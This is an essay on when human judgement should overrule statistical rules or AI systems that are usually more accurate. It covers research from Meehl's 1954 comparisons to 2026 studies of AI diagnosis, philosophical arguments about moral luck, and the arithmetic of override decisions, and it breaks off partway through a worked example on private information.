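# When human judgement beats machines that usually decide better

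## Why do machines usually decide better than people?

Research on human and machine judgement compares the decisions of trained people with those of a formula, an AI model or a robot on the same cases. A machine here is anything that turns inputs into a decision without human judgement in the individual case, such as a points table for parole or a language model that reads hospital notes. The comparisons go back to the 1920s, and machines have mostly done better in medicine, psychology, education and criminal justice. People sometimes overrule a machine that has a better record than their own and turn out to be right. Researchers disagree about whether these successes reflect skill or luck, and about whether anyone could identify such cases beforehand. Judging that dispute requires knowing why machines usually do better.

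### Meehl's comparison

The modern debate dates from 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Psychologists at the time were divided over whether we can learn anything about an individual from general rates. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the two positions. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because his future depends on the causes at work in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered such objections by arguing that a doctor who treats a patient based on earlier patients is already relying on past frequencies, often from only a handful of cases.

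Meehl turned the quarrel into something researchers could test. They start with a set of facts about a person, such as test scores, a life history and an interviewer's ratings, and a question with few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. In clinical prediction, a person combines the facts in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In mechanical prediction, the facts are combined by a fixed procedure, such as an equation, a table or a simple count, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same result. The researchers then check both sets of predictions against what happened.

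The comparison between machines and people covers only how they combine data. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, call Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them crucial, and an early study shows why. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Staff rated its thirty items from social histories and psychiatric examinations. Some items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were highly interpretive judgements about character. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reproduce the results by category of outcome. Over all 343 patients, they work out at about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists,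 even though the psychiatric staff probably had a hand in judging the outcomes they had predicted. Because the scale also relied on human impressions, its advantage came from adding them up by a fixed method.

The oldest study in this literature used an even cruder method. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 21 factors for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees as favourable or unfavourable, then counted the favourable ones. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Accounts of how the prison psychiatrists compared differ in detail. Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. In Recht's figures, the count matched or beat both of the psychiatrists he lists. The count also gave a prediction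 for every man, while the psychiatrists left a sizeable share undecided.

By 1954, Meehl had found about twenty such studies. He scored one in the clinicians' favour, but a later critic showed that its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. With that correction, the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in every study.

### What 136 studies found

The largest test of Meehl's conclusion is a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) that William Grove and four colleagues published in 2000. They looked for English-language studies, from the 1920s onward, that predicted human behaviour or something related to health and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction. They found 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons. The predictions included medical diagnoses, success in training, parole violations and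 the bankruptcy of firms. The human judges ranged from people with no experience of the task to medical subspecialists.

Grove's team excluded studies in which the people and the rule made predictions about different individuals, since one side might have had easier cases. For the same reason, they excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the rule could not. They also required that the rule use only information the clinicians also had. In most of the studies they included, the clinicians had additional information.

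The team took each study's median difference in accuracy and counted it as decisive only above a set margin. Recht describes that margin as about five percentage points, but Grove and Meehl's own definition is stricter, equivalent to a rule being right 60% of the time and a clinician 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinicians. Recht's shares from the final paper are nearly identical, at 46%, 48% and just under 6%. When the rule was ahead, it was also far ahead more often than the clinicians were when they led. A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 48 predictions. In Recht's summary, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were level and 10% favoured clinical judgement.

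The "roughly level" category is wide enough to include a real advantage of several points for either side, so the results show that people seldom beat rules by much, not that rules nearly always beat people. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the rule, because a formula costs less than a professional's time.

Grove's team had hoped that the eight exceptions would reveal fields in which people do better, but the eight did not cluster in one subject or profession and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to a mixture of sampling error and the extra information that clinicians usually had. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how people fared against the rule. The analysis was better suited to finding a profession that beats the rule than to finding a type of patient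 on whom most professionals would beat it. Each study was represented by a single median, which could not show whether the clinicians did well on some of their cases.

### Why a fixed rule does better

Consistency explains a good part of machines' advantage. A rule always gives the same output for the same input. A person may judge the same file differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon because of tiredness, mood or the file that came before. This variation lowers accuracy even if the person's general approach is sound.

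Suppose a parole officer has a policy for weighing the facts that would give the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. In a random 20 of the 100, she gives the opposite answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the prisoner. Her policy would have been right in about 16 of those 20 cases and wrong in 4, so she ends with about 80 − 16 + 4 = 68 right answers. A machine that applied her policy every time would beat her by about 12 percentage points, even with no insight she lacked. In general, someone who has a policy with accuracy *a* but reverses its answer at random in a fraction *e* of cases will have an accuracy of *a* − *e*(2*a* − 1). This loss depends on the departures being random, and an officer who departed from her policy mainly where it was wrong would do better than the policy.

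The second advantage of statistical methods is that they decide how much each fact should count by fitting its weight to known outcomes. For instance, previous offences might turn out to predict reoffending three times as strongly as age does. People have to learn these weights from experience, which is a poor way to learn them. A psychiatrist on a parole board may never hear what happened to most of the men she assessed, and the few she does hear about are likely to be the ones who made the news.

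Formulas can work well without fitted weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes calls a linear model "proper" when its weights are the best available for predicting the outcome, and "improper" when they come from a cruder source, such as intuition or a decision to weight every fact equally. He showed that even improper models did better than clinical intuition when both predicted a numerical result from numerical facts. Burgess's count of favourable factors was an improper model. In the 136 studies, weighted equations did better than plain sums, so fitting does help. But much of the benefit seems to come from choosing sensible facts and treating them the same way every time.

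People also give too much weight to what is vivid. A study that Theodore Sarbin published in 1943 suggests how this can harm their predictions. He compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus other test scores, a personality inventory, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies. They also interviewed the student themselves. The two methods did about equally well for women, but for men the equation accounted for 8% more of the variation in grades. If the extra material had any value, counsellors who weighed it well should have predicted better than the equation. The hour of conversation and eight pages of detail probably drew their attention away from two less vivid numbers that predicted grades better.

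### Bail and diagnosis

Modern machine learning keeps these advantages and can find patterns among far more facts than Burgess could count. A well-known demonstration concerns bail. Soon after an arrest, judges in New York decide whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases to make that prediction and asked what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail.

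Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had been freed. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels: outcomes exist only for the people who were released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around it in part because cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They could take the defendants whom lenient judges released and have the algorithm pick the riskiest to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare crime among the defendants still free with crime among those the stricter judge released, using only known outcomes.

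In one simulation the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also considered that judges might have other aims, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial inequity. All categories of crime fell in their results, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. The simulation replaced the judge with the algorithm, so it doesn't show how well judges decide when they see an algorithm's advice and can override it. Later work on New York bail by the economist Ashesh Rambachan supports the general finding but does not establish it for every judge. He estimates, as Courthouse News reports, that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

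AI systems are now being compared with people on work that Meehl left to clinicians. In October 2026 Microsoft announced results, published in *Science*, for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* that the system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 36% for physicians who were free to look things up. The system works step by step, with a single language model playing five roles, which include keeping a ranked list of three possible diseases, choosing tests and looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. In one example, a patient had suffered months of falls and weak legs, with bleeding gums and lost teeth. An ordinary GPT-5 model fixed on a neurological explanation, as people often fix on an early idea, and never found the cause. MAI-DxO's set procedure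 corrected this error. The system connected the gums with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet almost without fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

The physicians in that comparison were generalists, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, and cases that a journal selects for their difficulty are unlike those doctors see on an ordinary day. A hospital study published in *Science* in April 2026 partly addresses that concern. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave real emergency room records to an OpenAI model, o1-preview, and to two experienced physicians. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model, according to Fortune (2026). The model was right or very close in 67% of early emergency cases and the physicians in about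 50% to 55%, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*. The gap is much smaller than Microsoft's, and the model was already old when the study came out. Diagnosis is also only one part of emergency care. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* notes that doctors must act on details that may never appear cleanly in a record, and quotes one of the researchers, Peter Brodeur, on the risk that a model names the right disease but also recommends tests that could harm the patient.

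### Recht's objection

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist, accepts the evidence from Meehl onward but doubts what people infer from it. He calls the contest between people and machines "a rigged game" because it requires a short list of possible outcomes, facts in a form that a machine can process, and a score averaged over many cases. Under those conditions, he argues, statistical rules do better almost by definition.

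His argument is a short piece of decision theory. Each case has recorded facts *x* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster must give the same forecast *p* to all cases with the same recorded facts, and receives a penalty *S*(*p*, *y*) for each. Now sort the *N* cases into groups with identical facts. Let *n*ₓ be the size of a group and *q*ₓ the share of it in which the event happened. The average penalty is then

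*S*avg = Σₓ (*n*ₓ/*N*) [*q*ₓ *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*, 0)].

Within each group, the best forecast depends only on *q*ₓ and the penalty. If the penalty is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², the best forecast is *q*ₓ, the group's own rate.

Suppose 100 law school applicants have identical files, and 70 of them will graduate. Forecasting 0.7 for every applicant gives an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while forecasting 1 for everyone gives 0.30. If the score counts right answers instead, the best policy is to predict that everyone will graduate, which is right 70 times. An adviser who tries to pick out the 30 who won't graduate, using only these files, will be right 58 times on average. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the general point that the choice of how to measure success determines which procedure is best.

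This argument explains less of Meehl's finding than it seems to. The formula identifies the best possible rule with hindsight, and the rules in the early studies were far from it. Burgess weighted 21 factors equally, and Wittman assigned weights by judgement from earlier research. The mathematics does not guarantee that such rough rules will beat an experienced psychiatrist, so their success was an empirical finding about psychiatrists. The derivation also assumes that both sides work from the same facts, but the clinicians had more in most of the 136 studies. Under Recht's own scoring, an adviser with useful additional facts about the 100 applicants could get more than 70 right and win on average. The studies therefore favoured the clinicians in this respect, but the clinicians still seldom won.

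The objection is stronger when people apply these results outside the conditions that produced them. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and he protested for decades against readers who thought he wanted to abolish clinicians. Recht adds that a rule built on past rates becomes less accurate as the population changes, and that medical risk scores often stay in use for years after they have lost their accuracy. Doctors and judges may also be weighing benefits that the score leaves out, in which case a better score need not mean a better decision. Kleinberg and colleagues could answer that worry for the aims they measured, such as violent crime and racial disparity, but this kind of test can't cover aims that nobody has specified.

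One of Recht's three conditions is less restrictive than it was in Meehl's day. AI systems now diagnose diseases from untidy notes better than the physicians in the 2026 studies did, and that task is hardly a multiple-choice question. Recht himself notes that machines can process a growing range of material. The rest of his criticism still applies, because those studies also needed a correct diagnosis to score answers against and reported an average.

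### Better on average

An average is the right basis for deciding whether to give a whole stream of cases to a machine or to a person, if one of them must handle every case. To be the better choice, the machine needs only average superiority, meaning that its errors are fewer or do less harm in total across all the cases. A machine can have average superiority and still do much worse than people on some kinds of case, as an invented example shows.

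| Kind of case | Number of cases | Machine's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 95 | 190 |
| Unusual | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 200 |

The machine makes far fewer mistakes overall, so a study that reported only the bottom row would show it to be clearly better. On the unusual cases, however, it makes three times as many mistakes as the person. Its consistency is a disadvantage there, because a rule that is wrong about a kind of case will keep making the same mistake. These might be what the literature calls broken-leg cases, after an example of Meehl's, in which the machine's inputs don't include a rare and decisive fact.

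If the person took over only those 50 unusual cases, the total would fall from 125 errors to 105. If she took over 50 routine cases, mistaking them for unusual ones, the total would rise to 130. Meehl saw that a clinician who says "This one is different" is making the same kind of judgement, and he ended his book by demanding that researchers count how often such judgements are right. "Always the actuary will have the final word", he wrote. That count covers only the cases the clinician singles out, so researchers can't get it from a machine's record over all 1,000.

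## Is a person who rightly overrules a better machine merely lucky?

In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, the philosopher Millar and the legal scholar Kerr argue that a doctor who overrules a machine and saves her patient was only lucky, even if she seems to have shown skill. Their argument concerns urgent decisions in which a person disagrees with a machine whose record is better than people's. If they are right, the doctor's success gives a hospital no reason to let doctors overrule such a machine again.

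### The argument from moral luck

Millar and Kerr write about what they call expert robots. Their main example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and that IBM then adapted for medicine. They call a robot an expert when strong evidence shows that it can consistently perform a well-defined set of tasks that we associate with human experts, with better results on average than the average human expert. The best human experts may still outdo such a robot.

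Millar and Kerr also think an expert robot such as Watson is more than a tool. Watson's programmers can read its code but can't predict its answers, which depend on a vast and changing body of data. Human experts, similarly, can't write down everything they know. The sociologist Harry Collins found that scientists who try to repeat an experiment from a published description often fail until they have worked alongside someone who has done it. When a doctor and an expert robot disagree, Millar and Kerr therefore treat them as two experts, each with grounds for their view.

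Their main premise comes from evidence-based practice, the principle that professionals should do whatever the best available evidence favours. If the evidence shows that one drug brings down a high fever better than another, a pharmacist ought to recommend it. The same reasoning applies to the choice of who decides. If the evidence shows that a robot diagnoses better than doctors do, a hospital ought to act on the robot's diagnosis rather than a doctor's.

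When a robot and a doctor judge the same case, it makes no difference which one the hospital follows if both are right or both are wrong. If only the robot is right, following it saves the patient, and the doctor can justify deferring to it by citing its record. A doctor who overruled it would have no comparable defence to offer the family. If only the doctor is right, following the robot harms the patient, but Millar and Kerr hold that the decision to follow it was still justified, because the evidence at the time favoured the robot. They acknowledge that people may forgive a doctor's mistake more readily than a robot's, but they don't accept this as a reason to leave the doctor in charge, since the robot by definition makes fewer mistakes.

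Millar and Kerr accept that a doctor who rightly overrules the robot may have shown real expertise, but they say that such cases are "always cases of moral luck". The term comes from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel, and refers to judging people for things outside their control. If two drivers are equally careless and only one hits a child, we blame that driver more, although chance made the difference. Similarly, a doctor who overrules the robot disagrees with it and feels sure of herself whether her decision will save the patient or kill him. Only the outcome distinguishes the two cases, so a doctor whose override succeeds has not followed any method that would produce good outcomes in general.

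A doctor who rightly overrules a robot might say that her evidence was clearly better than the robot's. Millar and Kerr answer that when experts disagree, both sides tend to think their own evidence is clearly better. A rule that let doctors overrule the robot whenever their evidence seemed clearly better would allow bad overrides as well as good ones.

Millar and Kerr limit the argument to urgent decisions, where the person has time to disagree with the machine but not to compare reasons, as with a patient whose illness is advancing fast or a car in heavy traffic. They regard disagreement as relatively unproblematic when there is time to examine both sets of reasons. They also exclude plain malfunctions, such as Watson's answer on *Jeopardy!* that placed Toronto in the United States. People are clearly justified in overruling the machine in such cases, though Millar and Kerr warn that these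 errors are hard to recognise in the moment.

These limits exclude every case in which the doctor could check the robot's reasons or see that it had broken down, so they also exclude many of the cases in which she could tell a good override from a bad one. The conclusion follows easily for the cases that remain. But urgency doesn't always leave a person with so little evidence. Suppose a system recommends penicillin for a patient who is close to death, and the doctor notices a bracelet that warns of a penicillin allergy. She can read it in a second and doesn't need to compare rationales.

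Millar and Kerr appeal to the principle that a doctor should use the best evidence she has, which also allows her to consider the bracelet. They cite a well-known account of evidence-based medicine in which a good decision combines the individual clinician's expertise with the best research. The robot's record is strong evidence about whom to trust in general, but what the doctor can see in front of her is evidence too.

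### The broken leg

Paul Meehl considered this kind of case in his 1954 book, with an example that Grove and Meehl retell. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 0.84. The equation may be excellent, but broken legs are so rare that the people who built it left them out.

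An average success rate describes a group of cases, and every case belongs to many groups. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's chance of dying within the year. An actuary would start with the death rate for white men of 75. The rate is higher for those with a damaged heart valve, lower if they also walk five miles a day and have given up smoking, and higher again if the heart muscle has thickened. Each figure is correct for its group. Similarly, a robot's 90% success rate is correct for all its cases together, but its rate among patients who wear an allergy bracelet may be very different. A doctor who has seen the bracelet should care about the rate for those patients.

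Such facts matter even though each is rare. Grove and Meehl point out that there may be a great many of them, which together affect a sizeable share of cases. If 50 unrelated facts each turn up in one case in 1,000, nearly 5% of cases will have at least one.

Meehl was nevertheless wary of people who used the broken leg to excuse their own judgement. In 1957 he returned to the question of when to use one's head instead of the formula, and he set demanding conditions. In Grove and Meehl's later restatement, the broken leg justifies an override because both the fact and its consequence are almost certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everybody knows from universal experience that a man in a hip cast can't get about. People accept this whatever their training or preferred theory of behaviour.

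Most claimed exceptions fall well short of this. A parole officer might disregard a risk score because a prisoner has found a new sense of purpose. But she may be wrong about the purpose, and nobody knows how far a sense of purpose prevents crime. Grove and Meehl advise clinicians to accept that the equation generally outperforms them, and to set a high threshold for overruling it.

People left to themselves set the threshold for overriding too low. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, looked at studies in which experts saw a statistical rule's prediction and could override it. The experts, they write, "inevitably find more broken leg examples than there really are", and would have predicted better by simply using the rule. Bishop and Trout recommend overriding only in very unusual circumstances.

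An experiment described in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) shows the problem on a small scale. Researchers asked people to pick past winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award and told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following this rule every time would have given 14 right answers. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often, and both groups averaged fewer than 14. The researchers had modelled the experiment on an earlier one by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which experts had a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis on a personality test and also did worse than the rule. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers had run such experiments in only a few settings.

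Feeling sure does not help much in finding the real exceptions. Bishop and Trout cite a 1977 experiment in which people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and only 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or higher. This supports Millar and Kerr's doubts about the doctor who says that her evidence is clearly better, but it doesn't count against the doctor who can point to a cast or a bracelet.

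### How often an override must be right

Millar and Kerr write that one of them is deeply sympathetic to doctors who trust intuition, but they concede that this sympathy is little help in assessing liability if a robot is right nine times out of ten and the doctor seven. These rates must cover all cases, not just disagreements, because two parties who give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right. The rates are enough to work out what a person must do to improve on the robot.

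Suppose a person and a robot each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent, so the person is right 70% of the time whether or not the robot is right.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Robot wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The person and the robot disagree in 340 cases. The robot is right in 270 of these and the person in 70, or about 21%. If the final decision followed the person in every disagreement, the number of right decisions would fall from 900 to 700. So Millar and Kerr are correct that the person should not have a general power to overrule the robot. This holds even if their errors are not independent. If she were right in all 100 cases that the robot got wrong, her total of 700 would mean that she was wrong in 300 of the cases it got right, so she would still be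 right in only one disagreement in four.

Suppose that a visible cue, such as the bracelet, is present in 40 of the 70 cases where only the person is right and in 10 of the 270 where only the robot is. If she overrules the robot only when she sees the cue, she does so 50 times, gaining 40 right answers and losing 10, which raises accuracy from 90% to 93%. She is still the weaker judge, and would be wrong in about four disagreements out of five if she always overruled the robot. Her 50 overrides are right 80% of the time because she makes them only when she sees the cue.

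The cue has to be much more common when only the person is right than when only the robot is. Let *h* be the share of the 70 cases that have the cue and *f* the share of the 270. Acting on the cue helps if 70*h* is greater than 270*f*, so *h* must be more than about 3.9 times *f*. In the example it is about 15 times *f*. If the robot were right 99% of the time and the person still 70%, the 70 and 270 cases would become 7 and 297, and the cue would have to be more than 42 times as common. A vague feeling that something is wrong is unlikely to separate the two kinds of case that well.

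For any single decision, let *q* be the chance that the person is right, given that she disagrees with the machine and given everything she can see. Her chance of error is 1 − *q* if she overrules the machine and *q* if she defers to it. If all errors are equally bad, she should therefore overrule it when *q* is more than one half. In the example, *q* is 0.21 when she knows only that they disagree, and the cue raises it to 0.80.

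Errors often don't cost the same. Let *c* be the cost of wrongly overruling the machine and *d* the cost of wrongly giving way to it. Overruling is better when (1 − *q*)*c* is less than *qd*, which means when

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *d*).

Suppose a machine recommends sending home a man with chest pain, and the doctor wants to keep him in overnight. If sending home someone with a heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, then *c* is 1, *d* is 9, and the break-even chance is 10%. A doctor who is right in only 21% of such disagreements should still keep him in. If the machine recommends keeping a patient she would send home, she should overrule it only if she is at least 90% likely to be right. The same doctor should therefore overrule the machine readily to be more cautious, but hardly ever to be less cautious.

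This advice assumes the machine treats both errors as equally bad. If its designers had weighted each error by how bad it actually is, the machine would recommend a night in hospital far more often, and the doctor would have much less to gain by overruling it.

Grove and Meehl use the one-half rule to argue against overriding a formula. Clinicians and the formula have the same success rate when they agree, so if clinicians were right more than half the time when they departed from it, they would do better overall. The 136 studies comparing people with rules show that people seldom do better, so clinicians' departures must tend to be wrong.

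The arithmetic is sound for all disagreements together, but Grove and Meehl see that it can't settle the question for deliberate exceptions. Many disagreements arise because the clinician weighs the same facts badly or inconsistently, with nothing special about the case in mind. If there are enough of these, a small number of good broken-leg overrides might not show in the totals. In the worked example, a study that compared only the totals, 900 and 700, would find the person much worse than the robot and would miss the 50 disagreements in which she is right 80% of the time. If she deferred to the robot in those 50 and changed nothing else, her score would fall from 700 to 670. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had addressed the question of deliberate exceptions.

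Another finding shows that people rarely see more than a formula does in the same numbers. Researchers can split a clinician's judgements into a part that a simple weighted sum of the facts would reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted-sum part is related to what later happened, which suggests that intuition adds nothing. But the method works only on facts that someone has coded and given to both the clinician and the formula, so it can't rule out good overrides based on a fact missing from the numbers.

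### Human correction

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned the break-even point into a theorem about people and machines that decide together. They record whether the person's first judgement was right, whether the machine's was, and whether the final decision was, writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong in that order. A case marked 101 is a good override, in which the person was right, the machine was wrong and the final decision followed the person. A case marked 010 is a bad override. Human correction is the condition that, when the final decision follows the person against the machine, the machine is wrong more often than right:

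Pr(101) > Pr(010).

The theorem also assumes that agreements stand, so that whenever the person and the machine give the same answer, it becomes the final decision. The final decision can then differ from the machine's only when the person overrules it. Each good override adds a right answer to the machine's total and each bad one takes one away, so

accuracy of the final decisions − accuracy of the machine = Pr(101) − Pr(010).

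The pair therefore beats the machine exactly when human correction holds. If the machine is more accurate than the person, a pair that beats the machine also beats the person, so complementarity holds exactly when human correction does. In the worked example, the difference is 40 − 10 = 30 in 1,000, a gain of three percentage points.

If the person is more accurate than the machine, the test is reversed. The pair then does better than either alone if, and only if, her own judgement is wrong more often than right in the cases where she gives way to the machine.

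The theorem shows why a person's overall accuracy is a poor measure of what she can add. Campagner and colleagues connect human correction to metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence tracks whether she is right. Someone with modest overall skill may have high metacognitive sensitivity. They add that this alone doesn't guarantee human correction, which also depends on how the final decision is made. The theorem doesn't show how to achieve human correction, and it counts all errors equally. A hospital can check the theorem's condition only on cases whose outcomes it knows.

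They then examined seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was real in two sets and simulated in five. Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians or AI alone in three sets, which concerned fractures on spinal X-rays, the severity of ulcerative colitis, and growths in the bowel. The counts for the bowel growths and for a study of knee scans, where there was no such gain, show how differently people can use the same kind of advice.

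| | Knee scans | Bowel growths |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| AI alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| Final decisions | 77% right | 80% right |
| Clinician overruled the AI and was right | 202 | 954 |
| Clinician overruled the AI and was wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Clinician gave way and the AI was right | 46 | 827 |
| Clinician gave way and the AI was wrong | 21 | 540 |

The radiologists who read the knee scans disagreed with the AI 507 times. They kept to their own view in 440 of those cases and were right in 46% of the 440. Across all 507, they stuck to 91% of their correct judgements and 84% of their incorrect ones, so whether they persisted had almost nothing to do with whether they were right. The endoscopists looking at bowel growths were much more selective. They stuck to 64% of their correct judgements and only 23% of their incorrect ones, and their overrides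 were right 79% of the time.

But the endoscopists were more accurate than the AI. So were the clinicians in the other two sets with a joint gain, by 79% to 78% on the X-rays and 83% to 80% on colitis. In all four sets where the AI was more accurate, human correction did not improve on it, and clinicians were right in only 39% to 49% of their overrides. Those four sets are the relevant ones for the argument about luck, and they favour Millar and Kerr.

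Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong machine can discourage people from intervening and catching its mistakes. But in their own counts across the four sets, clinicians held on to a wrong judgement against the AI's correct one 1,339 times, and gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 169 times. They were intervening too often, as Meehl had warned people would. A more accurate machine also makes fewer mistakes for people to catch, so sticking to their own judgement can do harm with a strong machine even if it works with a weak one.

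In the largest of these four sets, on bleeding in the gut, clinicians who disagreed with the AI stuck to 85% of their correct judgements and 63% of their incorrect ones, so they were more likely to overrule it when they were right. Perhaps they could partly tell which cases they had right, or perhaps the better clinicians were more stubborn. Either way, most of their overrides were still wrong, because the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

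People sometimes abandon an answer they share with the machine. Orthopaedists reading the spinal X-rays did so 26 times, 10 for the better and 16 for the worse. Campagner and colleagues prove a more general result that allows for this. For the final decisions to be better than both the person's and the machine's own answers, the net gain from overruling the machine and the net gain from giving way to it must each be larger than the net loss from abandoning shared answers. The orthopaedists made 45 good overrides and 9 bad ones, a net gain of 36, and they gained 33 by giving way. Both gains were larger than the net loss of 6 from abandoning shared answers. Their final decisions were 88% right, the largest improvement in the seven sets, though it is based on only 288 decisions.

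### When it is luck

Millar and Kerr are right about a doctor who overrules a better machine because she feels sure, but has no evidence that she tends to feel sure when the machine is wrong. Most overrides like hers will fail, and any that succeed are lucky. The clinical data suggest that many real overrides are of this kind.

A doctor can be justified in overruling the robot when a cue identifies the likely exceptions beforehand. Millar and Kerr object that an occasional success gives no systematic criterion for getting the best outcomes. But a cue that makes the doctor right in 80% of her overrides is a systematic criterion, and it deserves trust for the same reason the robot's record does. She is justified in acting on it even in the 10 cases out of 50 in which the robot turns out to have been right. Millar and Kerr defend people who follow the robot when it errs, because the evidence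 favoured it at the time, and the same defence applies to her.

People can act on some cues without a record of past cases. Nobody has counted how many men in hip casts go to the cinema, but we can still predict that one will stay at home. Most exceptions people claim are less certain than this but better founded than a hunch, and for these someone has to count how often they prove right. A clinician who believes she is better than the machine also needs a record. Grove and Meehl imagine 100 clinicians of whom one or two beat the formula, and ask what would entitle any of them to assume she is one of those two. Their answer is her track record, since without it she has only pride to go on.

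If a cue is good enough to justify an override, it may also be good enough to build into the machine. Dawes and colleagues recommend that a clinician who thinks a fact matters should record it, even if it is only an overall impression of the patient, and then test whether it improves the formula's predictions. This is often better than relying on overrides, but it takes time and enough similar cases to learn from. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, as Grove and Meehl note, and many will be too rare to give a stable rate. Until somebody has added the allergy to the patient's record, a doctor who reads the bracelet and withholds the penicillin has a good reason to overrule the machine and is not relying on luck.

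## What can a person know that the machine was never told?

The doctor who reads the allergy bracelet has private information, meaning facts she knows about a case that are missing from the machine's inputs. This is the simplest explanation of how a weaker judge can beat a better machine on some cases, because it requires no special insight. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, proposes that whether people or statistical models predict better depends partly on whether both have the same contextual information.

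Yet most of the clinicians in the 136 studies had information that the rule lacked, and they still seldom predicted more accurately. The extra information may have been useless, or the clinicians may have used it badly. Comparing accuracy can't show which, because someone can predict much worse than a machine and still know something that would improve its predictions.

### A worse forecaster with something to add

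Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a small model. An outcome *Y* depends on a recorded fact *X*, an unrecorded fact *U* and chance:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + ε₁.

All three parts average zero and are unrelated to one another. The machine sees only *X*, so its best forecast is *X* itself. The person sees both facts but combines them crudely. She notices only whether each is above or below zero, and she is inconsistent from one case to the next:

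*Ŷ* = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + ε₂.

Here sign(*X*) is 1 when *X* is positive and −1 when it is negative, and ε₂ is her inconsistency.

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose patients on a ward stay 12 days on average, and *Y* is a patient's stay minus that average. The facts in his record change the stay by −6, −2, 2 or 6 days, each equally often. A nurse also learns from talking to him whether anyone at home can look after him. His stay is 2 days shorter if someone can and 2 days longer if nobody can. Chance adds or subtracts another day, and the nurse's inconsistency shifts her forecast by a day in either direction.

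| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 12 days for everyone | 25 |
| Machine, using the record | 5 |
| Nurse, using the record and the conversation | 16 |
| Nurse's forecast, rescaled as well as possible | 13 |
| Colleague who uses only the record, as crudely as the nurse | 19 |
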